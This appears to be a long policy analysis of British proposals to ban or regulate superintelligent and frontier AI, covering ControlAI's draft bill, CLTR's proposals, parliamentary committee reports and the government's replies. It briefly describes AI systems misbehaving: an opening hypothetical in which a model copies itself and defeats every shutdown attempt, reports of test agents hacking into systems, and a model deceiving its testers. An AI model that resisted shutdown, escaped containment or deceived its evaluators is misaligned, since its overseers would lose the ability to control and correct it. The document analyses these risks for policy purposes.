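Suppose a company trains a model in a data centre in Kent and tests it against replicas of government networks. In repeated trials, the model shuts down police and army communications, copies itself to other machines and defeats every attempt to turn it off. The draft clearly covers this system. The company's lawyers could argue that real networks are better defended than the replicas, but they would have few other arguments.

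The draft makes the home secretary, not the technology secretary, responsible for enforcement, so the home secretary would act first. The minister could suspend a company's work on a "reasonable belief" that the company was breaking the law and that the work could contribute to superintelligence. A conviction would require much more, because a jury would normally have to be sure that the model met the definition after seeing the test logs and hearing expert witnesses on both sides.

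Suppose a British firm sells banks a tool that breaks into their networks to find weak points. The tool works well and follows its users' instructions. A criminal gang that stole it could use it to disable several police control rooms for a day.

It is unclear whether this tool is a superintelligence under the draft. It can make the police ineffective, but only for a day and in a few places, and the draft doesn't specify how much damage to national security is "serious". The danger also comes partly from the gang. NC12 described superintelligent systems as ones that can compromise national security "autonomously", but ControlAI left that word out of the bill's definition, so a prosecutor could argue that a dangerous tool counts even when a person is directing it. With no threshold to apply, the jury would have to choose between experts who disagreed about an attack that had not happened.

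Government inspectors could at least improve the evidence. Under the draft, they could compel the firm to give them access to the tool, then test it without the firm watching, so that the firm couldn't learn the test and train the tool to pass. AISI's staff would be the obvious people to do this. Sobel has said AISI should be the regulator. The draft doesn't name it, but would let the home secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority.

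A prosecutor might not need to settle the question, though, because the firm set out to make its tool better at breaking into networks, and under the draft, that alone counts as a step towards superintelligence.

### Controls on the steps before superintelligence

ControlAI calls these steps "precursors". The draft divides them into resources, skills and "accelerants", meaning research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The home secretary would have to list certain precursors in regulations and could add others later.

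The only resource that must be on the list is compute, the specialised computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The home secretary could designate the largest suppliers in Britain, which would then have to record who their customers were, how much compute each received and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its machines to break the law, much as banks already report suspected money laundering.

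Four skills must be on the list:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into serious harm
- obtaining money or credit on a scale that would buy staff or infrastructure
- developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. The wording is still broad. The high-risk technologies include vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, so a system that designed delivery vans unaided might qualify if the vans posed a substantial risk to public safety. An AI agent that ran a profitable online business by itself might have the financial skill.

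Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, for example by filtering their training data and making sure that training does not reward the behaviour. An improvement is material if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful. Regulations could set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence.

Automated AI research is the only accelerant on the list, and the draft would ban it outright. Companies could still use AI in their research as long as a person had specified or approved the goals and methods before each material stage. They would break the law if they set out to let AI systems make those choices themselves. The ban could affect work already under way. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister quotes a letter from AISI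 warning that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". AISI added that it was highly uncertain how far this would go.

The precursor rules would therefore matter long before anyone built a superintelligence. A company in Britain that deliberately trained a successor to Anthropic's Mythos to be better at breaking into computer systems on its own could be committing the draft's most serious offence, even if it planned to sell the model only to defenders. The draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. Following a voluntary code, including promises like those companies made in Seoul, would not be a defence either.

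### Offences and penalties

| Offence in the draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or helping to, deliberately or recklessly; deploying or operating it; pursuing automated AI research | Life imprisonment for a person; for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Failing to take the required precautions over precursor skills | A fine, with the limit set in regulations |
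| Concealing information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an official notice | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The draft bases the largest fines on the turnover of the convicted company and doesn't mention its parent, so the fine could be much larger if prosecutors charged Google rather than Google DeepMind. After a conviction for the most serious offences, the court would also have to order the company to give up the model, its training data and the hardware, and then have them destroyed unless they were needed as evidence.

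Recklessness is the part of the draft that would worry an ordinary developer. Someone acts recklessly if there was a substantial risk that their work would help to create superintelligence and they ignored it, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. A court would presume a substantial risk wherever the work had materially improved a precursor skill. It would give credit for extra precautions, but not for those meant to manage a superintelligence once built, so a company could spend heavily on keeping its systems under control and get no benefit in court. This follows from ControlAI's belief that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but a developer who disagreed would find it harsh.

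Employees could be guilty along with their company. To be cleared, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were involved in, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft softens this by protecting whistleblowers and creating a scheme for people to report accidents without fear of prosecution, if they had taken the proper precautions.

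The government could use some of the draft bill's powers even if no one had committed an offence. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the home secretary could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, and could renew the order after giving Parliament the reasons. Unlike NC12, the bill gives companies no specific right to challenge enforcement in the High Court, though they could probably still seek judicial review.

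The draft also contains errors that government lawyers would have to correct. For example, the section that sets the fine for failing to take precautions refers to the wrong part of the draft, which imposes a duty only on the home secretary.

### The duty to seek a treaty

The draft applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, so it also obliges the home secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition by treaty. The treaty should provide for inspections, allow other states to join later, and include measures to induce reluctant states to join. Meanwhile, the government would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on progress.

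No court could order China to sign a treaty, and a minister who held the meetings but achieved nothing would have complied with the law. But Parliament would see the negotiating aims in the first annual report, which would make it harder for a government to claim to favour a treaty while doing nothing to secure one.

The government would also need plans, within six months of the bill becoming law, for what to do if someone built a superintelligence anyway, in Britain or abroad. The plans would have to cover the armed forces and the continuity of government, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months.

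### How a ten-minute rule bill usually dies

The ten-minute rule allows a backbencher a short speech at a busy time of day, which most private members' bills do not get. UK Parliament's calendar for 8 September listed Sobel after questions to the Treasury, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands, and ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety. He told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He said that if it were developed in Britain, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

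One opponent may reply for the same length of time, and MPs can vote on whether to allow the sponsor to introduce the bill. If they allow it, the bill receives its first reading, a formality, and the sponsor names a Friday for the second reading, when MPs are supposed to debate its principle.

The bill then waits behind those of MPs who won a ballot at the start of the session, which get priority on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Debate stops at 2.30 pm, and a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs have not reached. Any of these can still pass its second reading without debate, but a single MP can prevent this by shouting "Object". As Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025) explains, a ten-minute rule bill has little chance of going further without either unanimous consent or government support.

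MPs objected to one bill after another in quick succession in the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025). One was the Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill, which was then rescheduled for September. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends is lost, and a supporter has to start again. A bill with the same name as the car parks bill was back on the list in November 2026.

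Sobel's bill was listed twelfth of 28 for Friday 13 November. MPs almost certainly did not debate it, because five hours is rarely enough for more than two or three bills. It is unclear whether somebody objected to it that afternoon or Sobel had already moved it to a later Friday, but it was most likely still waiting for its second reading in early December. Because the government opposed the bill, a later date would not improve its chances much.

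Sobel and ControlAI may have expected this. MPs often propose bills like this one to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The campaign statement left its supporters open to the charge that they want "binding regulation" without saying what it would contain, and a bill also answers that charge.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

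Three days after Sobel's speech, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement in 2027. They urged the government to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

Stan, drawing on *The Guardian*, reported that the signatories included 15 former government ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed, as did Baroness Foster, who had spoken in Lord Fairfax's debate in January. People who have run departments know how hard it is to enforce a law, so their support carries some weight, although they are no longer responsible for enforcing one.

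On the day Sobel spoke, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. Stan's report on the letter gives the same position.

Burnham later took up part of the other request. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, that countries must agree on a principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In the exchange that Byrne published, the two men also discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. The signatories could welcome the diplomacy, but a government can accept this principle and still let companies build superintelligence if it believes they will be able to control it.

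### Whether a British ban makes sense

Critics often complain that nobody can tell what such bans cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has, by the two sponsors' own account, the traits that Sanders and Casar would ban. This complaint applies less to the British definition, which a system that merely matches people at most tasks would not meet. It applies much more to the precursor rules, because better cyber skills are one of the main differences between each new frontier model and the last.

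Sobel replies that he wants to stop only one kind of AI. In his speech he praised what AI could do for science and medicine, and in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* he argued that Britain cannot safely use AI for growth unless it regulates the most advanced systems. ControlAI's draft gives developers some protection. The home secretary would have to show Parliament why the required precautions restricted no more than necessary, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. But these safeguards cover only the regulations on precautions, not the main offence, which carries a life sentence and which a developer could commit by improving the same skills. This gap would be the first thing to fix if the bill ever reached a committee of MPs.

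Opponents can also say that Britain would be banning something nobody does there. They could cite Baroness Berger's own complaint to Fortune (2026) about Britain's reliance on foreign models. If she is right, a ban would do Britain little harm but would also achieve little.

The bill could affect Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer with headquarters in London, even if the company never trained a model in the UK. Under the draft, work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in the UK. If staff in London designed a model and computers in Iowa trained it, a prosecutor could argue that the design work was enough to meet this test.

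It would also give that developer a reason to move its staff abroad, because the draft does not punish work done wholly outside the UK. A dangerous system built in California could reach British networks over the internet as easily as one built in Kent. Sobel describes a rogue power inside British data centres, but a minister can have those switched off and would have to ask the Americans to shut down one in California.

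The government makes a broader version of this argument. Replying to Lord Hunt's debate in January, the minister said that Britain's resilience depended on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and that it mattered who influenced and built the models (transcript on Parallel Parliament). The government was putting more than £500 million into a unit to support British AI start-ups and had announced five zones for AI infrastructure. On this view, if Britain drives developers away, it loses influence over what they build, and AISI probably loses some of its access to their models. The AI minister has since claimed that superintelligence is already effectively banned.

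ControlAI and Sobel accept that a national ban would not be enough without a treaty. The best argument for Britain going first is that other governments are unlikely to give up a technology at the request of one that is still free to build it. A ban would also be easier to pass now than after the start-ups and data centres Britain is funding have grown into an industry with thousands of jobs to defend.

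Britain would face the disadvantages of being the first country to ban superintelligence immediately, while the benefit would depend on what the US and China did. As a compromise, Parliament could pass the ban but delay the offences until a set number of other states had made the same commitment. ControlAI's draft would instead bring the whole law into force three months after royal assent, whatever other countries had done.

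## Supplying evidence to officials and select committees

ControlAI wrote a complete law and asked the government to adopt it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) instead offers officials individual measures that they could include in their own bill. These proposals need only a civil servant or a committee to find them useful, rather than a hundred signatures, which makes them easier to adopt but much harder to trace.

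### How CLTR reaches government

CLTR had contacts in government before frontier AI became a political issue. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) discusses how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks of every kind. Angus Mercer was CLTR's chief executive, and Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (CETaS and CLTR, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, came out about three months before the Bletchley summit. CETaS is a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, whose defence programme supported the work. This partnership probably helped CLTR get a hearing from officials who would be wary of a protest group.

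A civil servant who takes an idea from a briefing paper has no reason to credit the paper in a bill, so CLTR can't count its successes the way ControlAI counts signatures. Select committees leave a better record because they normally publish the written evidence they receive, which anyone can send when an inquiry opens. The committee chooses some witnesses to question in person, then publishes a report, and the government is expected to reply within two months.

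Campaign groups can also submit written evidence. In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026) sent a submission to the MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The group said it had helped to organise the Westminster Hall debate and had co-ordinated the letter about Google's safety commitments. These earlier campaigns gave it some credentials as a witness that a new group would lack.

AI companies can also hire people who know how government works. A think tank that relies on expertise and contacts is competing with companies that can pay far more for both. Anthropic, for example, appointed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September,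 Dame Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

### CLTR's proposal for incident reporting

Airlines and hospitals report accidents to authorities that investigate them and pass on what they learn. In 2024 CLTR proposed something similar for AI. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argued that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014, yet the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of them. That number covers only incidents that journalists noticed and mixes minor failures with serious ones, so it is a poor measure of danger. But it supports Shaffer Shane's complaint that ministers were likely to learn about new kinds of harm from the news.

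Shaffer Shane wanted the reports to serve three purposes. Officials could use them to see how AI was going wrong in practice and correct the rules. The reports would also help officials respond quickly to a major incident and investigate its causes afterwards. And the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, could check them for early warnings of larger harms. The system would cover misaligned agents and attempts to develop biological weapons, but also biased models, wrongly withdrawn benefits and chatbots that give dangerous advice, a much wider range of problems than ControlAI's campaign addresses.

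The first of three immediate steps was for the government to report failures in its own use of AI. Officials could extend public bodies' existing standard for recording their use of algorithms to cover incidents. Second, the department would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. Third, it would build a team to investigate reports, perhaps starting with a pilot database.

None of these steps put a duty on developers. They were easy for a government to accept because officials could begin without waiting for Parliament. But a company that discovered its model deceiving its testers could choose not to report it, so the incidents most relevant to frontier AI might never reach the database.

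*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is more demanding. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough. Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. If a company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur make a pathogen, and a researcher then got it to do so, the company would have to report this even though nobody had been hurt. Officials would hear about dangers earlier than if companies only had to report harm. But unless someone checked the claims, a company could reduce its reporting by making fewer or vaguer ones.

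### CLTR's proposal for emergency powers

CLTR's next major proposal, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025, dealt with what ministers could do after a serious incident had begun. Its subtitle referred to improving emergency preparedness through "the UK AI bill and beyond". According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the report found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

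TIME reported that CLTR particularly wanted officials to have the power to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. If terrorists were using a model to disrupt the electricity grid, for example, officials might first need the company's records to find out which accounts the terrorists were using and what the model had told them. Officials could then order the company to close those accounts or withdraw the model from the British public. Without such powers, they can only ask, and the company can refuse or delay.

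Unlike the shutdown power in Alex Sobel's amendment NC12, the second power could work even if the model ran on computers abroad, as long as the company wanted to keep doing business in Britain. It would be nearly useless against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer has published its internal numbers.

CLTR designed these powers with an AI bill in mind, but about two months later Liz Kendall told MPs she was not thinking about an all-encompassing one. A proposal that stands alone can survive such a setback because ministers can attach it to another bill. In March 2026, ControlAI tried to attach a similar idea to another bill through an amendment.

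### The human rights committee's call for an AI bill

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026, for different reasons. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten sessions with witnesses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on 14 September and called on the government to introduce a dedicated AI bill, set up a new regulator and ban the most dangerous uses of AI.

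The committee's summary describes harms that people are already suffering, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places without consent. The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and its summary does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

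This emphasis reflects much of the evidence the committee heard. The witnesses at its hearing on 29 October 2025 came from Glitch, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, transcript, 2025). Privacy International (2025) had told the committee in writing that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in the UK "with this level of abandon". It blamed the government for promoting AI tools without first creating a legal basis for using them. ControlAI, by contrast, worries mainly about companies building systems that no government could control.

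The two kinds of campaigner could even disagree about whether Labour's original bill was worth having. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness complained that the government had described the bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. But a bill confined to future frontier models would cover the systems that matter most to a group worried about superintelligence.

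They agree more about who should be responsible. The committee found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to spot risks. The committee's 20 recommendations include duties on developers to look for and prevent harm (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Its proposed oversight body would cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Ministers have said they want to regulate most AI at the point of use, which would leave out much of that chain.

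A new regulator would join at least 13 others in Britain that have responsibilities for AI, none of them dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At a hearing in February 2026, regulators warned the committee that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer co-operation. Safety groups that want a frontier AI law should take this warning seriously, because a regulator without specialists could not judge a developer's evidence.

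Sobel chaired the committee when it agreed the report, one day after he introduced his bill to prohibit superintelligence. Another member, Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored NC12. These links do not establish that ControlAI had captured the inquiry, because Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, chaired the hearings in October and February. Alton did see a connection with existential risk, and in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) he described quoting warnings from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton. But the bans that the committee proposed were on uses of AI, including, according to Rijo, inferring people's emotions. The committee's summary shows no sign that Sobel tried to win his colleagues over to a ban on building superintelligence.

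### Guardrails for Growth

The second report is much closer to what the safety groups want. It came from the committee that monitors the business department, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne and known until the autumn as the Business and Trade Committee. The committee had already spent months on AI and jobs when it asked in July to meet AISI. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the meeting.

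The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its new inquiry on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. This was a good way to test both sides, since the companies had to answer people with inside knowledge of their work.

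Exactly four weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November. The pace favoured organisations that already had proposals ready, because a group that started writing after the first hearing would have had little time to influence the text.

The committee makes an economic case for regulation. It argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses adopt it, and that they won't adopt what they don't trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. At the bottom of that range, the gain would be about £12 billion. The estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

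Ministers can hardly dismiss the argument that AI's benefits depend on public trust, because they make it themselves. In a UK Parliament transcript, Kanishka Narayan tells the human rights committee that Britain can capture the opportunity of AI only "if people adopt it with trust". Byrne's committee replies, in effect, that the year's incidents with escaped AI agents, some of which got into government systems, have made people less willing to trust the technology.

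The report lists ten things that Britain lacks or has too little of:

1. Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk
2. Legal powers to obtain access to models
3. Independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release
5. Evidence of safety before release
6. Compulsory incident reporting
7. Powers to restrict or halt deployment
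8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. Liability and redress
10. Protection for whistleblowers

In its report, the committee disagrees with the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The committee says such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. This argument is as much democratic as technical, and it would hold even if every company had chosen sensible thresholds.

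Access to models is the most immediate problem. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and the day before the report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warned in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to models before release had been under threat. They also consider AISI highly effective and say its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. If they are right about both, Britain could lose a good source of information simply because a company changed its policy.

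Controls inside companies would matter in a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, when agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face. A law that applied only once a model was released would have taken effect too late. Containment rules would apply during the tests, and reporting rules would require the company to tell the government what had happened. Enforcing these rules would still be difficult because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

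This also limits the proposed power to stop a model. Open-weight models are even harder to stop, because the developer can't recall a model once someone has downloaded it, which is why the committee lists irreversible release separately.

The report's summary says that AISI "is not a regulator" but doesn't name a body that would use these powers. Sobel wants AISI to have them. AISI already has the expertise, but companies might voluntarily share less with it if its staff could use what they learned to block a release. A separate regulator would avoid this problem but would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

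The committee doubts that one law would be enough and suggests that five approaches may be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how these would fit together. Ministers who dislike the idea of a single large AI bill could therefore accept much of the report. The human rights committee, by contrast, asked for a dedicated bill.

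### Tracing the recommendations

Several of the ten gaps resemble things campaigners had asked for, but the resemblance alone proves little. Even a footnote to a group's evidence would show that the committee had used the evidence, but not that it had changed anyone's mind. It is more useful to check how closely a recommendation matches a group's proposal and how many others had proposed the same thing.

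The evidence that any one group influenced the committee is weakest on compulsory incident reporting. CLTR called for an incident reporting system in 2024, but Shaffer Shane said at the time that a broad consensus of experts, the American and Chinese governments and the EU already believed in the idea. In June 2026 MPs debated an amendment with a 72-hour reporting deadline. In September Onwurah asked Narayan whether the reporting requirements were adequate, and in October he said the government was considering the reporting of near misses. The committee also wants reporting to be compulsory, which was not one of CLTR's three immediate steps. CLTR deserves some credit for working on the subject early, but the committee could have reached this conclusion without reading CLTR's paper.

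Nobody outside government can take credit for the idea of legal access to models either. In May 2024 the Commons science committee, then under a Conservative chair, called on the next government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing, according to Wired-Gov. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported that Labour's planned bill would have made the companies' voluntary promises of access legally binding. The committee was asking ministers to return to a policy they had once supported. PauseAI UK's letter to Google may have helped show why the voluntary system was inadequate, since it prompted Google to admit that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release.

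The power to restrict or halt deployment is a closer match. In September 2025 CLTR proposed restricting public access to models, and six months later ControlAI helped to draft NC12, an amendment containing a shutdown power. Chris Bloore, one of the MPs who co-sponsored NC12, sits on Byrne's committee, so at least one member knew that proposal well. CLTR's proposal is nearer to what the committee describes because both concern the availability of a model, while NC12 was about switching off computers after a network had been compromised.

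CLTR and NC12 both wanted powers for emergencies, but the committee lists a general lack of power to restrict or halt deployment, which could also cover a model that looks too dangerous before anything has gone wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, addressed similar questions about emergencies. It is plausible that CLTR and ControlAI made the committee more receptive to a power to halt deployment, but the summer's hacking incidents would have raised the question anyway.

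The idea of a frontier AI regulator was also familiar. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had said that one "may eventually be needed", while noting disagreement about whether to create it soon or leave it to a later bill. The institute is not hostile to the technology industry, so support for a regulator is weak evidence of a safety campaign's influence.

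The early footnotes in *Guardrails for Growth* point to other influences. The committee cites the OECD, the government's own assessment of AI and a speech by the head of MI5. It cites an April hearing, at which the Business and Trade Committee questioned the professors Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, for the idea that Britain could export AI testing and assurance. It supports its central claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone can manage the risks, with answers to questions numbered between 6 and 23. These answers probably came from the former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who spoke first in October and had recently seen things inside the companies that no outside think tank had.

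The committee's ten gaps and five approaches do not include a ban on developing superintelligence, which is ControlAI's most distinctive demand. The committee does want an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027. ControlAI's supporters had asked the prime minister in September to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The timing and forum match, but Andy Burnham had himself said in September that AI would top the G20 agenda, and a safety convention would not have to ban anything.

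### What the government has said so far

Ministers were due to answer the human rights committee by mid-November, and it is unclear whether they did. Their reply to *Guardrails for Growth* is due in mid-January 2027. The nearest thing to a response so far came on 30 November, when Burnham set out four principles to the Liaison Committee. Byrne, who was questioning him, said they echoed many of the principles in his committee's report.

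In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham's first principle is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. His second is that developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. His third is that independent experts must be able to check whether companies are managing the risks, and might even work inside the laboratories. His fourth is that AI should be a force for good. The first three correspond roughly to the committee's gaps on stopping models, reporting incidents and verifying safety claims.

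The committee wants legal powers and duties, whereas Burnham described his four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", consistent with his preference for agreeing international principles first. A company could endorse all four principles and still refuse AISI access to its next model.

Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work, and Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the leading companies would really go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to them, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry, worried about the pace themselves, had told him intervention was needed.

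## How ministers answered the campaigns

Until the autumn of 2026, ministers told anyone who asked for a frontier AI bill that Britain already regulated AI where people used it, so it did not need a separate law for the companies building it. Baroness Lloyd gave this answer to the Lords on 17 November 2025 and defended it at length on 4 June 2026. Kanishka Narayan gave MPs a shorter version on 20 May, and peers heard it again on 16 July.

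### The case for managing without a bill

The argument starts from AI's many uses. The same model may help a chemist look for new drugs, a bank assess a loan and a teacher plan a lesson, and the possible harm differs each time. In the June debate, Lloyd said that existing regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors (Hansard, 2026). The medicines regulator, for example, is developing an AI tool to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients. A new AI regulator would have to learn medicine before it could judge such a tool, and would also have to learn banking and law.

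Ministers also deny that there is a legal vacuum. According to Westminster Brief, Lloyd told peers in November that AI "is already regulated in the UK". She later gave data protection law and the Online Safety Act as examples. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

Ministers say they fill gaps in the law when they find them. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 let the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. "We will legislate where we need to", a minister said in July, according to another Westminster Brief transcript. If Parliament passed a law early, based on a guess about where the technology was heading, it might impose the wrong duties for years.

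The government relies on AISI for the most powerful models. Lloyd said AISI had tested more than 30 of them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. When Anthropic first gave a few partners access to Mythos, AISI received the model for safety testing without Britain threatening a fine, and it was the only government body outside the United States to do so, according to Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer.

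Most frontier developers are foreign. Lloyd said in November that Britain needed to talk to the United States and the European Union because AI is not developed only in the UK. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in June, went further and said Britain would constrain itself if it adopted restrictions that other countries and terrorist groups ignored.

### Why the case does not explain the change of policy

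Ministers say that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That is consistent with Labour's manifesto, which promised duties on only a handful of companies. The government's position is a good argument against a law covering every use of AI, but it doesn't explain why ministers gave up a narrow law on frontier developers.

The Conservative peer Lord Harper put this to Lloyd in June, when she had seven minutes left to answer. She replied that AI has many applications and that regulators know their sectors. Both points were already true in July 2024, when the government said it would seek to legislate.

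Lord Watson, a Labour peer who told the House that he had joined ControlAI's campaign, argued that the risks of a model like Mythos arise while a company is developing it. If a London firm trained a model that was very good at breaking into computer systems and kept it for its own staff, the regulators of hospitals and banks would have nothing to inspect, because no hospital or bank would be using it. Lord Holmes asked Lloyd about consistency and about what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She answered only the part about consistency, which she said was not always the most important principle.

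The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion after considering a different set of harms. It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and found that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems.

Relying on AISI has a different weakness, because companies can refuse to give it access to their models. In September, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI access to its latest model before release. In his October statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models, including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. By then AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks seem to have worked,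 which supports the voluntary approach, but an arrangement that needs such high-level efforts to maintain is not very secure.

Tarassenko worried about the government's own commitment. He said in June that a future government could close AISI overnight because it was only a unit inside the science and technology department. He had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot. Less than two months after his remarks, Burnham's new government broke up the department, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. AISI survived the breakup despite having no statutory protection.

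Testing also achieves little unless someone can act on the results. Anneliese Dodds told Narayan in May that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than three million sexualised images. He replied that many of the images were already illegal. The law helps police and regulators act after the event, but that would be of little use after the kind of disaster ControlAI warns about.

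The promise to legislate when needed assumes that ministers will recognise the need in time. AISI has cast doubt on this. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. They warned that clear evidence of it "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. A government that waits for such evidence may therefore have to legislate in a hurry. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

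Baroness Harding wanted to avoid that. In June she asked again for a commission like Baroness Warnock's, followed by a green paper and a white paper, the usual stages of government consultation. This would produce a better law than an emergency bill, but Parliament did not legislate until 1990, six years after Warnock's committee reported. Campaigners who believe the danger is a few years away can't wait that long.

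### Whether regulation would drive companies away

Lord Young, a Conservative, said in June that the last thing a growing industry needed was more regulation, which he expected to favour big companies with compliance departments over small newcomers. The previous November, another peer, who advises small AI companies, claimed that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI firms and could cost a business up to €500,000 a year. Lloyd said that peer had made "an extremely good point" about how Britain regulates.

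These are reasonable objections to a broad law. They apply much less to a law limited to frontier developers, because the small firms Young wants to protect don't build frontier models.

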